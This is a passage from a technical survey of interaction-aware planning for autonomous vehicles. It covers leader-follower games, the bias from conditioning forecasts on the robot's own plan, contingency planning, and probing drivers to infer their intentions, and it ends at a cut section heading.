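A leader-follower model gives the robot an advantage by assuming that it leads. On the road, drivers often have to settle who leads. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes merging as a quick and sometimes repeated negotiation through drivers' movements or signals such as honking. Leading also requires the other driver to see the leader's choice in time. If neither driver knows what the other is about to do, the game becomes one of simultaneous moves, as *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) explains.

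In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, He, Dong and Li (2025) infer whether the driver is a leader or a follower. A follower picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the merging game, the worst outcome is −10 for going and 0 for yielding, so a follower yields. A leader assumes that the other driver is a follower, and therefore goes. Both players can have the same role, in which case two leaders crash and two followers both wait.

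The robot starts with a probability for each role, predicts what the driver would do next in each, and compares the predictions with what the driver does. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and expects a speed of 10.2 metres per second from a leader and 9.6 from a follower, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If it measures 9.8, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the driver is leading from 50 to 34 percent. After three such measurements the probability is 12 percent, low enough that going is the better choice in the merging game.

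Earlier versions of this model kept each driver's role fixed throughout an encounter. He and colleagues let it change, assuming that a driver who sees the robot acting as a leader will tend to become a follower. The robot can then plan to persuade the driver to follow, using separate branches for the possible roles. They demonstrated this only in simulation, at an intersection with one other car. The robot also assumes at every planning cycle that the driver has no opinion yet about which role the robot is playing, even if the driver has been watching it for several seconds.

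## Why predictions conditioned on the robot's own plan are too optimistic

A game-based planner needs the driver's reward function and a theory of how the driver chooses a response. A neural network can make plan-conditioned predictions without either by learning people's responses from recorded traffic. But networks trained in the usual way predict that people will accommodate the robot more than they actually do, and the way a planner uses these predictions can add to the optimism.

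### What conditioning gains

An early version is *PRECOG* (Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues, 2019). Its network moves all the cars forward one short step at a time. Each car's next position depends on where every car has been so far, plus a random term that represents its driver's own choices. To condition the forecast, the software sets the robot's choices so that it reaches a given goal, and leaves the other drivers' choices random. The researchers tested this on recordings of real traffic, so no robot carried out the plans. The goal they supplied was the place that the recording car had actually reached. In scenes with two cars, conditioning reduced the squared error for the other car from 1.23 to 0.87 square metres. With five cars, the improvement for the nearest one was much smaller, from 2.37 to 2.32.

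*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues at Waymo, 2021) describes a network trained on 19 million traffic scenes. The network takes one car's entire future trajectory as an input and forecasts the other cars' trajectories in a single pass. During training, that input was the trajectory the car went on to drive in the recording. Giving the network this trajectory reduced the average prediction error for the other cars by about 10 percent, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres.

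Conditioning forecasts on the robot's plan can also improve planning. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), a planner with plan-conditioned forecasts did better than one without them, and about as well as one given the other cars' recorded futures. The *INTERACT* planner made about 6 points less progress in simulated lane changes when its forecasts weren't conditioned on the robot's plan, but on a broader set of difficult scenes the change made almost no difference.

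### Watching a manoeuvre and making one

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) identified a flaw in training these predictors on recorded traffic. In a recording, the car that stands in for the robot has a human driver who was responding to the other cars, so its trajectory is evidence of what they did. A network trained on such recordings learns to use this evidence, but a robot's plan doesn't contain it, because the plan is made before the other cars act.

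Suppose that drivers on a roundabout slow down for a waiting car 30 percent of the time. The waiting driver pulls out in 90 percent of cases when the other car slows, and in 1 percent when it does not. Among the recordings in which the waiting car pulled out, the share in which the other car had slowed is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.01} \approx 97\%$$

A network trained on these recordings would predict that if the robot plans to pull out, the other car will almost certainly slow down first. But if the robot pulls out regardless of what the other car does, the other car will have slowed first only 30 percent of the time. Some of the remaining drivers will brake when they see the robot move, and others may be too close to stop.

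Let $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_R$ be the robot's planned trajectory, $\mathbf{x}_H$ the person's trajectory and $x^0$ the starting state. The network learns the conditional distribution

$$p(\mathbf{x}_H \mid x^0,\, \mathbf{x}_R = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_R)$$

which describes what people do in cases where the other car was seen to follow that trajectory. The planner needs the interventional distribution

$$p(\mathbf{x}_H \mid x^0,\, do(\mathbf{x}_R = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_R))$$

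where $do$ means that the robot follows the trajectory whatever the person does. Forecasting from this second distribution is interventional prediction.

Tang and colleagues explain the difference with a causal diagram. In recorded traffic, arrows run from each car's state at one moment to both cars' states at the next, because each driver reacts to the other. Making the robot follow a fixed plan deletes every arrow that leads into the robot's states. The person still reacts to the robot, but the robot's later movements no longer carry information about what the person did earlier.

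The formulas show the same thing. If each driver reacts to the previous step, the interventional distribution is a product of the person's reactions:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_H^t \mid x_H^{t-1}, \hat{x}_R^{t-1})$$

The conditional distribution is proportional to that product with one more factor at each step:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_H^t \mid x_H^{t-1}, \hat{x}_R^{t-1})\; p(\hat{x}_R^t \mid x_H^{t-1}, \hat{x}_R^{t-1})$$

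The added factor is the probability that a human driver in the robot's place would make the robot's next move. For an aggressive plan, this probability is high only if the other person has already started to yield. The conditional forecast therefore gives most of its weight to futures in which that person yields early, as if they already knew the plan.

### Two cars 15 metres from a crossing point

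Tang and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a simulation. A person's car and a robot car start 15 metres from the point where their paths cross, with the person driving at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. The person follows a standard formula for how drivers accelerate and brake, with random variation added. At each moment, the car that would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed has right of way, and the other aims to stop there. At first the person has right of way, since they would arrive in 1.9 seconds and the robot in 3. The robot plans to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second.

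If the person holds a steady 8 metres per second, the right of way switches to the robot after 0.75 seconds. By then the person is 9 metres from the crossing point and would have to brake at about 3.6 metres per second squared to stop there, more than twice the rate the formula treats as comfortable. If they do not brake, the robot reaches the crossing point after 1.75 seconds, when the person's car is 1 metre from it.

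The researchers calculated the conditional forecast by giving more weight to simulated futures in which a human driver in the robot's place would have been likely to drive the robot's plan. In this forecast, the person in the other car always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers made the robot carry out the plan in repeated simulations, the person sometimes did not yield, and when they did, they began to slow much later than forecast. Some runs ended in a collision, although a planner using the conditional forecast would have judged the manoeuvre safe.

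The simulation shows that the error can make a dangerous plan appear safe, but not how often this happens in real traffic, where most cars are not on a collision course and drivers do not follow a formula.

### Testing for information from the future

In an interventional forecast, a person's movement over the next two seconds cannot depend on what the robot will do in the fourth second. Tang and colleagues based a test on this that needs only recorded traffic. They divided the robot's six-second future into three two-second segments and measured how much each one helped the network predict other cars' motion during the first two seconds. If the network's forecasts are interventional, the second and third segments should not help.

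Their measure is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide credit among people who produce something together. For segment $j$ out of $n$, it is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \big[\nu(S \cup \{j\}) - \nu(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all segments, and $\nu(S)$ is the forecast's accuracy when the network receives the true segments in $S$ and plausible guesses for the rest. The formula averages the improvement from replacing the guess for segment $j$ with the true segment, over every combination of the other segments.

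In a test of Trajectron++, a well-known forecasting network, conditioning on the first segment of the robot's plan reduced the error in the predicted two-second position by 0.033 metres on average, and the two later segments reduced it by 0.012 and 0.011 metres. About two fifths of the benefit therefore came from movements that had not yet happened by the two-second mark. These averages are small and vary widely between scenes, as expected when most cars barely interact. The leak came from a part of the network that summarises the robot's whole future and uses the summary to predict every step. Blocking this route reduced the contribution of the later segments to almost zero.

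Blocking the leak also made the network look worse on one standard measure, which scores the probability a forecast gave to what really happened. The original network improved this score by 13.4 percent over forecasts that ignored the robot's plan, while the corrected network improved it by only 4.8 percent. Their distance errors were nearly the same. In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with a different Waymo network. Its main accuracy score improved by 8.2 percent when the network was given the other car's complete future, and by 3.7 percent when it was given that future only step by step.

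The faulty version scores better offline because recordings contain only what people did around drivers who were also reacting to them. One driver's later movements in these recordings are a clue to what the other did earlier, and the faulty version uses that clue. A competition based on accuracy alone would therefore choose the network that is worse for planning. It is unclear how much of the 10 percent improvement that Tolstaya and colleagues reported comes from predicting reactions, because their network also receives the whole future trajectory at once.

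Seff and colleagues describe a robot car waiting behind another car. In recordings, cars that move off in this situation usually do so because the car ahead has moved. A network with the leak may therefore predict that the car ahead will move if the robot plans to drive forward, and the planner may judge that plan safe and drive into a stationary car. Tolstaya and colleagues point to a related error in their own results, in which two cars in parallel lanes slow for the same traffic light and the network treats one car's braking as information about the other's.

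### Self-delusion

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a more general form of this error in models that learn to predict sequences, including language models. In this error, which they call self-delusion, a model treats an action it chose itself as evidence about the world.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns only from the expert's choices and their results will find that every opened box contains the prize. Suppose a machine then uses this model to choose a box. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks at random. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the machine opens. If the machine treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it concludes that

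$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$$

and expects to win every time. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the choice reveals nothing:

$$P(\theta = a \mid do(a)) = P(\theta = a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In traffic, the hidden fact could be a wave that the sensors did not capture. Suppose drivers in the recordings often pulled out because the other driver had waved them on. The network learns that when a car pulls out, the other driver tends to wait. It then predicts that drivers will wait for the robot too, even though nobody has waved it on.

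Hiding the robot's later movements from the network does not solve this problem. Once the simulated robot has started to pull out, its past movement alone suggests that someone waved. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their step-by-step model. More recordings of the same kind would not help either, because the hidden fact influenced the expert's choices in all of them, as Ortega and colleagues explain. The error is small if the sensors capture nearly everything the drivers were responding to.

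### Optimism from the planner

A planner that doesn't confuse observation with intervention can still be too optimistic, for example if it assumes the other driver will follow, as leader-follower models do. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) objects that two cars have no practical way to agree on who leads unless they can communicate.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) tested a similar assumption with pairs of small vehicles. A model that assumed the partner would do the best thing available matched recorded human driving slightly better, by 0.04 metres. The advantage disappeared when two simulated vehicles both used the model, because their assumptions were incompatible. Assuming the worst made the vehicles hesitant and reduced their progress by about 5 percentage points.

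A planner is also too optimistic if it considers only the most likely response. Suppose the network correctly estimates a 70 percent chance that a driver will yield. The planner then plans as if the driver will certainly yield. In the merging game from the previous section, going first was the better choice only if the chance that the driver would not yield was below about 15 percent, but this planner would go first whenever that chance was below 50 percent.

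Finally, an optimiser tends to select plans whose forecasts are wrong in the robot's favour. Suppose that 100 candidate plans each have a true collision risk of 5 percent, and that the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be close to zero, so the optimiser will choose a plan that seems almost free of risk. This effect grows with the number of plans it searches.

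*INTERACT* measured something similar. Its planner makes one forecast for each of five rough plans, then adjusts each plan while keeping its forecast fixed. A penalty keeps the adjusted plan close to the original. When the designers removed the penalty, the car made more progress (4 points on one benchmark) but kept a safe time to collision less often, by 6.3 and 6.7 points on the two benchmarks. The optimiser had moved the car into space that the other cars were forecast to leave free in response to the original plan.

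Recorded traffic contains few crashes, so such errors are more likely to be optimistic. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes this problem in world models, networks that generate possible futures, often as video. Models trained on ordinary driving tend to generate safe outcomes for dangerous situations. If a model rarely generates a collision, a reckless plan can look as safe as a careful one. Developers nevertheless present many such models as able to predict what would happen under a different manoeuvre, according to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026).

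### Collisions in simulated merges

In August 2026, Mustafa and colleagues compared five planners in a driving simulator. All five used the same forecasting network and the same kind of optimiser, so they differed mainly in how they used the forecasts. In one test, the robot car merged from an on-ramp as another car approached. The researchers ran each planner 20 times with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

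| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan, several responses | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11.5 s |
| Forecast conditioned only on the previous cycle's plan | 5 of 20 (25%) | 7.8 s |
| Forecast for each plan, likeliest response only | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7.5 s |
| Forecast for each plan, several responses with fixed probabilities | 3 of 20 (15%) | 9.1 s |
| Mustafa and colleagues' planner, several responses with changing probabilities | 0 of 20 | 8.3 s |

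Mustafa and colleagues attribute the collisions of the three plan-conditioned baselines to overestimating how cooperative the other driver would be. The forecasting network predicts step by step, so it could not have used the robot's later movements to predict the driver's earlier ones. The results therefore concern the other sources of optimism. One baseline considered several responses from the driver and still collided in three runs. The predict-then-plan robot took longer to merge but still collided.

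These samples are small. A planner with a true collision rate of 10 percent would have no collisions in 20 runs about 12 percent of the time. The difference between two collisions and five could easily be due to chance. The researchers built all the baselines themselves, and the human drivers were simulated.

The plan-conditioned baselines did not always drive aggressively. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, they collided in 5 to 10 percent of runs and deadlocked in 10 to 30 percent. The new planner had no collisions and one deadlock. For a third test, a merge into the adjacent lane, the paper reports 20 runs for each planner, but success rates such as 37.5 and 56.25 percent are impossible with 20 runs. All the rates in that test would fit 16.

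### Remedies

Predicting one step at a time fixes the leak from later robot movements. The software places the robot at the next point of its plan, the network predicts everyone else's next movement using only what has happened so far, and the process repeats. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) applies this method to simulated traffic, replacing one car's accelerations with five seconds of constant braking and letting the other cars respond. Most of them hardly changed their motion, because the network had learned that this car did not affect them.

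*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) gives a related rule, called causal consistency, under which two candidate plans that are identical for the first two seconds must have identical forecasts for those two seconds. A network that takes each whole plan as input breaks this rule. A step-by-step network that samples responses at random must use the same random numbers for both plans to satisfy it.

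The length of the time step also matters. Seff and colleagues let the predicted road users react to one another every half second, and note that drivers generally need at least that long to lift off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes. When they let the road users react less often, the forecasts became less accurate and included more collisions that would not happen.

To avoid relying on a single response, Mustafa and colleagues sample several for each candidate plan and weight them by their probability. The weights change along the plan. If the robot edges forward and the driver in one sampled future does not slow down, that future may become more or less probable at each later step, depending on how well it fits what the network has learned. This also gives the planner a reason to use probing. The planner combines the sampled responses into an estimated collision probability $\hat{P}$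 and adds a risk cost:

$$C_{\text{risk}} = \omega_{\text{soft}}\, \hat{P} + \omega_{\text{hard}}\, \mathbf{1}[\hat{P} > \delta]$$

The first term raises the cost steadily with the risk, and the second adds a large penalty once the risk exceeds the threshold $\delta$. A 30 percent chance that the driver will not yield now counts against the plan, even though yielding is more likely. The cost still depends on the accuracy of $\hat{P}$, so if the network wrongly gives the dangerous response almost no probability, the plan will look safe.

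A stricter option is to plan for the worst plausible response. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains separate models for the robot's behaviour and for how the surroundings respond. The planner can then look for the action that works best in the worst of the predicted futures, rather than assume a lucky response. This kind of caution can make a robot hesitate, as the side-by-side vehicles did.

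Other safeguards limit what the optimiser can exploit. *INTERACT* keeps each plan close to the one used for its forecast. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest first checking whether a human driver would be likely to follow a candidate plan, because the network has little basis for predicting how people respond to unusual plans. Tang and colleagues recommend detecting unfamiliar plans before the planner relies on forecasts for them. Such checks would also rule out some safe manoeuvres that people rarely make.

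Better data could help with the missing crashes. The network in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* learns from videos of real accidents as well as routine driving. *BranchDrive* (2026) uses a simulator to restart the same scene with different robot actions, so engineers can compare a forecast with what happens after each one. But the other drivers are simulated, and the paper warns against treating their responses as exact evidence of cause and effect on real roads.

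Hidden signals such as a wave are harder to deal with. Engineers could in principle have a robot choose its manoeuvres at random and record how people respond, so that its choices are unrelated to anything the sensors missed. On a public road, the robot would then sometimes pull out in front of drivers who do not intend to yield.

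## Plans that branch on what the person does

A planner that accounts for several possible responses from a driver may still search for a single path that works for all of them. Often it only needs to commit to the next second or so, because by then the driver will have begun to brake or kept going. A contingency plan has a shared first part and separate continuations for different human responses. The branching time is when the robot is assumed to know which response is happening.

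### One opening and several continuations

Suppose the person might respond in $K$ ways, and the robot gives response $k$ the probability $b_k$. Let $\mathbf{u}_0$ be the robot's actions up to the branching time, and $\mathbf{u}_k$ its actions afterwards if response $k$ is happening. The planner solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{u}_0, \mathbf{u}_1, \dots, \mathbf{u}_K} \; C_0(\mathbf{u}_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\, C_k(\mathbf{u}_0, \mathbf{u}_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\mathbf{u}_0, \mathbf{u}_k) \text{ being safe under response } k, \text{ for every } k$$

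The first term is the cost of the shared part, and the sum is the expected cost of what follows. The safety condition applies to each branch separately. The branch for a driver who yields can therefore cross in front of the other car, even though the same path would cause a crash if the driver kept going. The shared part only has to keep every branch feasible.

A planner can search for a single path that is safe in every future by solving the same branching problem with all the continuations forced to be identical. If it plans only for the person's most likely response, it keeps that branch and ignores the safety conditions of the others.

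Suppose a driver yields with probability 0.7, and the robot has three options:

| Option | Driver yields | Driver keeps going | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ease forward, then decide | 2 | 12 | 5 |

The planner that assumes the most likely response goes immediately, because it considers only the case where the driver yields, which has zero cost. The planner that needs a single path that is safe whether or not the driver yields waits. A contingency planner eases forward, which has a cost 2 higher than going immediately if the driver yields and 2 higher than waiting if the driver doesn't. Easing forward has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of yielding is between 20 and about 98 percent, so the robot doesn't need a precise estimate of that probability.

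The safety condition rules out going now, no matter how likely the driver is to yield. But it protects just as strictly against very unlikely responses. If the list of responses includes a driver who speeds up to close the gap, the shared part of the plan must leave the robot a safe option in that case too, and the robot may hardly move.

### Fixed futures and people who react

*Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2013) presents an early planner of this kind for cars driving close to vehicles with unknown intentions. The planner computes several contingency paths for uncertain forecasts of how the other vehicles will move. The forecasts do not depend on the robot's path, so this is predict-then-plan with branches. Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) call such planners passively contingent in *Contingencies from Observations*.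 These planners can prepare for a driver who brakes but cannot predict that edging forward will make the driver brake.

In *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (2021), Chen, Rosolia and colleagues made the probability of each branch depend on the robot's planned path. (Model predictive control is another name for receding-horizon planning.) In their overtaking test, the other car could hold its speed, slow down or move into the robot's lane. Its motion within each branch was fixed, but a branch became less probable if the manoeuvre would bring the other car too close to the robot's planned path. The tree split every eight time steps, into three branches and then nine, and the software solved the planning problem within a tenth of a second.

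The robot nudged forward at the start, which lowered the predicted probability that the other car would change lanes. After 2.5 seconds that probability was very low, and the robot overtook. A planner that looked for a single path that was safe for all three of the other car's possible manoeuvres stayed behind it. But the simulated driver chose its manoeuvres using the planner's own probabilities, so the test could not show whether a nudge would deter a real driver.

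*Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg, 2023) models drivers as reacting to the robot's actions and adds a neuroscience model of how they make decisions. In simulation, its planner produced assertive manoeuvres that conveyed the robot's intent.

Rhinehart and colleagues learned the reactions from data instead. Their main example is a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the robot does not have right of way. No fixed path into the junction is safe because the oncoming driver may not stop, so the best fixed plan is to wait outside until the other car has passed. A better plan is to enter the junction, see whether the driver yields, and then turn or wait.

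Their network predicts step by step, as *PRECOG* does, and the planner fixes only the random terms that stand for the robot's own choices. At each step, a rule combines the robot's term with the positions all the cars have reached to determine its next move. The same terms can therefore make the robot turn if the other driver slows and hold back if not. Because the plan can branch at every step, the planner doesn't need a set branching time.

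In a benchmark of common driving situations in the CARLA simulator, Rhinehart and colleagues found that this planner did much better than planners without contingencies, which failed fundamentally. One comparison planner chose the other drivers' terms as well as its own, as if it controlled everybody. It was overconfident and could make errors it could not recover from.

### Choosing the branching time

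Most contingency planners need a branching time. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, examined its effect using the example of a pedestrian in the middle of the road who might go left or right. In their method, the robot plans one path for each intention. In each branch, the pedestrian best-responds to the robot's path, while the robot minimises its expected cost over all the branches. The solution is a Nash equilibrium with the added constraint that the robot's actions must be the same in every branch until the branching time.

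If the branching time is immediate, the constraint disappears and the robot must choose at once between two unrelated plans. With even odds, it has a 50 percent chance of being on a collision course. If the branching time is the end of the five-second horizon, the plan never branches, so the robot treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard. Over 70 starting positions for the pedestrian, plans that branched after about one second had a lower trajectory cost than plans that never branched. The difference was especially large when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road, because whichever way they went, the road would be clear by the time the robot arrived.

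Hardy and Campbell set the branching time with a hand-designed rule, while Peters and colleagues re-estimate it in every planning cycle. For each intention, their software simulates the person following the predicted path exactly, updates the robot's belief after each simulated observation, and records when the belief becomes nearly certain. The branching time is the latest of these recorded times. With two intentions, the threshold for near certainty corresponds to about 96 percent certainty.

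Suppose the robot thinks a driver has a 70 percent chance of yielding. A yielding driver would brake at 2 metres per second squared, and any other driver would hold their speed, so the two predicted positions are 4 centimetres apart after 0.2 seconds and 1 metre apart after 1 second. If the robot measures the car's position every 0.2 seconds and allows for a standard deviation of half a metre around each prediction, it would recognise a yielding driver after 1 second. It would take 1.2 seconds to recognise one who keeps going, because it initially thought yielding was more likely. The branching time is therefore 1.2 seconds. If yielding drivers braked half as hard, it would be 1.6 seconds.

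A real driver may lift off the accelerator without braking, which fits neither prediction well. The robot then reaches the branching time without enough evidence to choose a continuation. Replanning lets it postpone the choice, but by then it is closer to the other car, and a few more tenths of a second of shared motion may leave too little room to stop. If it takes the cautious continuation, easing forward costs 12 whatever the driver intended, which is more than waiting would have cost. If it assumes the driver will yield, and being wrong costs 100, the expected cost is about 31. Setting the branching time later than necessary avoids these problems but makes the plan more cautious.

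Peters and colleagues compared the planners in six-second simulations of the pedestrian crossing and of a highway overtake, with five levels of noise in the robot's model of how people act. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which each failed in less than 1 percent of runs. The contingency planner was also more efficient than the planner that never branched. This advantage depended on estimating the branching time, because a version that always assumed the uncertainty would resolve at the next step did worse. A version given the true branching time did best, so better estimates would help.

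The simulated people in these tests each had one fixed intention from the planner's list and played their part of the equilibrium for that intention. Real people may have an intention that isn't on the list, or change their minds. The tree also grows quickly, since two drivers with three possible intentions each give nine combinations, and the time to solve the game generally grows with the cube of the size of the players' strategies. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) builds on the method by using contingency games for the lower level of a two-level planner.

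### How much weight the worst branch gets

Minimising the expected cost works well if the branch probabilities are right. Chen and colleagues allow for errors in these probabilities by using conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. This equals the expected cost when $\alpha$ is 100 percent and approaches the cost of the worst outcome as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

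In the earlier example, easing forward has a cost of 12 in the worst 30 percent of cases and 2 in the rest. With $\alpha$ at 90 percent, its risk-adjusted cost is about 5.3, well below the 10 for waiting. With $\alpha$ at 10 percent, its cost is 12, so the robot waits. The robot switches from easing forward to waiting when $\alpha$ drops below 37.5 percent. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their overtaking test. With $\alpha$ at 90 percent the robot overtook, and with $\alpha$ at 10 percent it stayed behind the other car, much like the planner that had to find one path safe in every future. A designer who distrusts the forecasts can therefore lose most of the benefit of branching by setting $\alpha$ too low.

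*RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar adjustment with learning during the encounter. The robot keeps a belief over how each road user might behave and uses it to weight each possibility in its short-term plan. According to an earlier version of the paper (2024), a separate risk measure adjusts the balance between efficiency and robustness, and the planner can handle several vehicles at once in simulated traffic. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) applies contingency planning to road users who may be hidden from the robot's view.

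### Probing

In a contingency game, the robot takes the branching time as given when it plans. Unlike a robot that probes, it does not account for the possibility that different initial actions might reveal the person's intention sooner.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave the robot a reward for learning. Let $b_t$ be its belief about a hidden trait of the driver, such as whether they are paying attention. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(b) = -\sum_\varphi b(\varphi)\log b(\varphi)$ measures how uncertain that belief is, where $\varphi$ runs over the possible traits. At each step the robot's reward is

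$$r_R = \mathcal{H}(b_t) - \mathcal{H}(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

The difference between the entropies is the information gained. The term $r_{\text{goal}}$ rewards the robot for its ordinary task, which includes avoiding collisions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between this reward and the information gained.

This favours edging forward. Suppose again that the driver has a 70 percent chance of being the yielding kind, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the robot holds back, both kinds of driver carry on as before and it learns nothing. If it edges forward, suppose a yielding driver brakes 90 percent of the time and the other kind 10 percent of the time. The robot's belief that the driver is the yielding kind rises to 95 percent if it sees braking and falls to 21 percent if it doesn't. On average the entropy drops to 0.43 bits, so the robot expects to gain about 0.46 bits.

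Sadigh and colleagues predicted the driver's reactions with their leader-follower model, and represented a distracted driver by putting less weight on avoiding collisions. The planner produced three probes: nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver, and inching into a junction.

Eight people then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. The probing robot identified both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately than a robot that only watched, because probing made the difference between the two groups' driving much larger. When it judged a driver to be distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed away from the junction.

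The study measured how well the robot estimated attention but did not test whether it drove better as a result. In the two highway tests, the robot could have stayed in its lane, so it created a risk to get information it did not need. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and that probing might change the trait it is meant to measure, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. Their longer 2018 paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reports that probing also made the robot more efficient.

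### Learning only what is worth knowing

Dual-control planners that have no separate reward for information plan over the robot's own future beliefs:

$$V(x, b) = \min_{u_R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, c(x, u_R, u_H) + V(x', b')\,\big]$$

Here $V$ is the lowest expected cost from state $x$ with belief $b$, $c$ is the cost of the current step, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the state and belief after the robot sees the person's action $u_H$. Information lowers the expected cost only if it could change what the robot does later.

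The driver who brakes 90 or 10 percent of the time shows how this works. Suppose the robot eases forward, continues if it sees braking, and otherwise gives way. In 63 percent of cases the driver yields and brakes, at a cost of 2. In 3 percent the driver brakes but then keeps going, at a cost of 100. In the other 34 percent the robot sees no braking and gives way, at a cost of 12. The expected cost is

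$$0.63 \times 2 + 0.03 \times 100 + 0.34 \times 12 \approx 8.3$$

This cost is higher than the 5 that a contingency planner would calculate by assuming certainty, but still lower than the cost of waiting. If the reaction revealed nothing, the robot would have to give way every time at a cost of 12, so waiting from the start would be better. The robot therefore probes in the first case but not in the second, although its objective has no term for information.

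Solving this equation exactly is impractical for continuous motion because the planner would need a value for every combination of state and belief. Hu, Fisac and colleagues published an approximate version in 2024. Mustafa and colleagues describe it as implicit dual control, in which the planner carries its uncertainty about other drivers forward through the plan. Their own planner, which had no collisions in the August 2026 merging comparison, also probes without a separate reward for information.

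### Leading people to reveal their goals

A robot can also learn a person's goal by arranging the situation so that their next move gives it away. In September 2026, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, tested this in a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek. They look for critical decision points, situations in which people with different goals would act differently. Each situation $s$ has a score

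$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar{\pi}_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \bar{\pi}_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $\bar{\pi}_i$ gives the probability of each next action for a person with goal $i$, and $D$ measures how far two such distributions differ.

Suppose a person is making either a salad or a stew, which share many ingredients. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients but does not put anything in the bowl or the pan. The person then has to decide where to put the kale, which reveals the dish. The robot does the steps that suit many recipes and leaves the person the steps that reveal more about the dish. It looks four moves ahead, considers the five most likely actions at each move, and weighs the information it expects to gain against how useful its own action would be.

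In the cooking simulation, the robot and a simulated person took turns to prepare one of 30 recipes, which needed 18.7 steps on average. Ghose and colleagues ran each recipe three times with each method and counted the steps taken beyond the minimum.

| Method | Extra steps on average |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
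| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal without steering the person | 11.0 |

The new method typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The information-gain robot often took overly specific actions, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie. Ghose and colleagues had themselves adapted the information-gain method from driving, so its result may be weak evidence of how well it works on the road.

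In hide-and-seek, a robot tried to catch a hider whose route it did not know. The robot let the hider see it, which made the hider flee towards a place where possible routes diverged. The robot then moved out of sight, and once the hider resumed its route, the robot could tell where the hider was going. This robot caught the hider sooner than two alternatives in all four simulated settings. With real robots in a laboratory, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A robot that chased the hider whenever it was visible took 24 steps longer, and one that explored at random took 39 steps longer.

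The study recruited no participants. The simulated people followed recipes or routes from the robot's own list, and in the physical trials one of the researchers played the human. The method also assumes that people take turns, make no mistakes and keep the same goal. Someone who fetched the wrong ingredient or changed their mind about what to make could mislead the robot when it was relying on their choice.

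Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign of the information term. The paper calls a high disagreement score informative, but its general algorithm adds that score to a cost that the robot minimises, which would steer the robot away from critical decision points. The cooking version uses cosine similarity, which is low when two beliefs differ, and this may explain why the robot still behaved as intended.

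## Tests of whether modelling mutual influence helps

Planning around people's reactions takes extra computation and an extra model, so it needs evidence of a benefit. The cleanest test would keep the robot, the controller and the people the same, and change only whether the forecast of people's motion depends on what the robot does. Few experiments come close. In the cafeteria study, planning with joint forecasts was much safer than planning with separate ones, but the results of a laboratory study from January 2026 were less encouraging.

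### Five models of people in one controller

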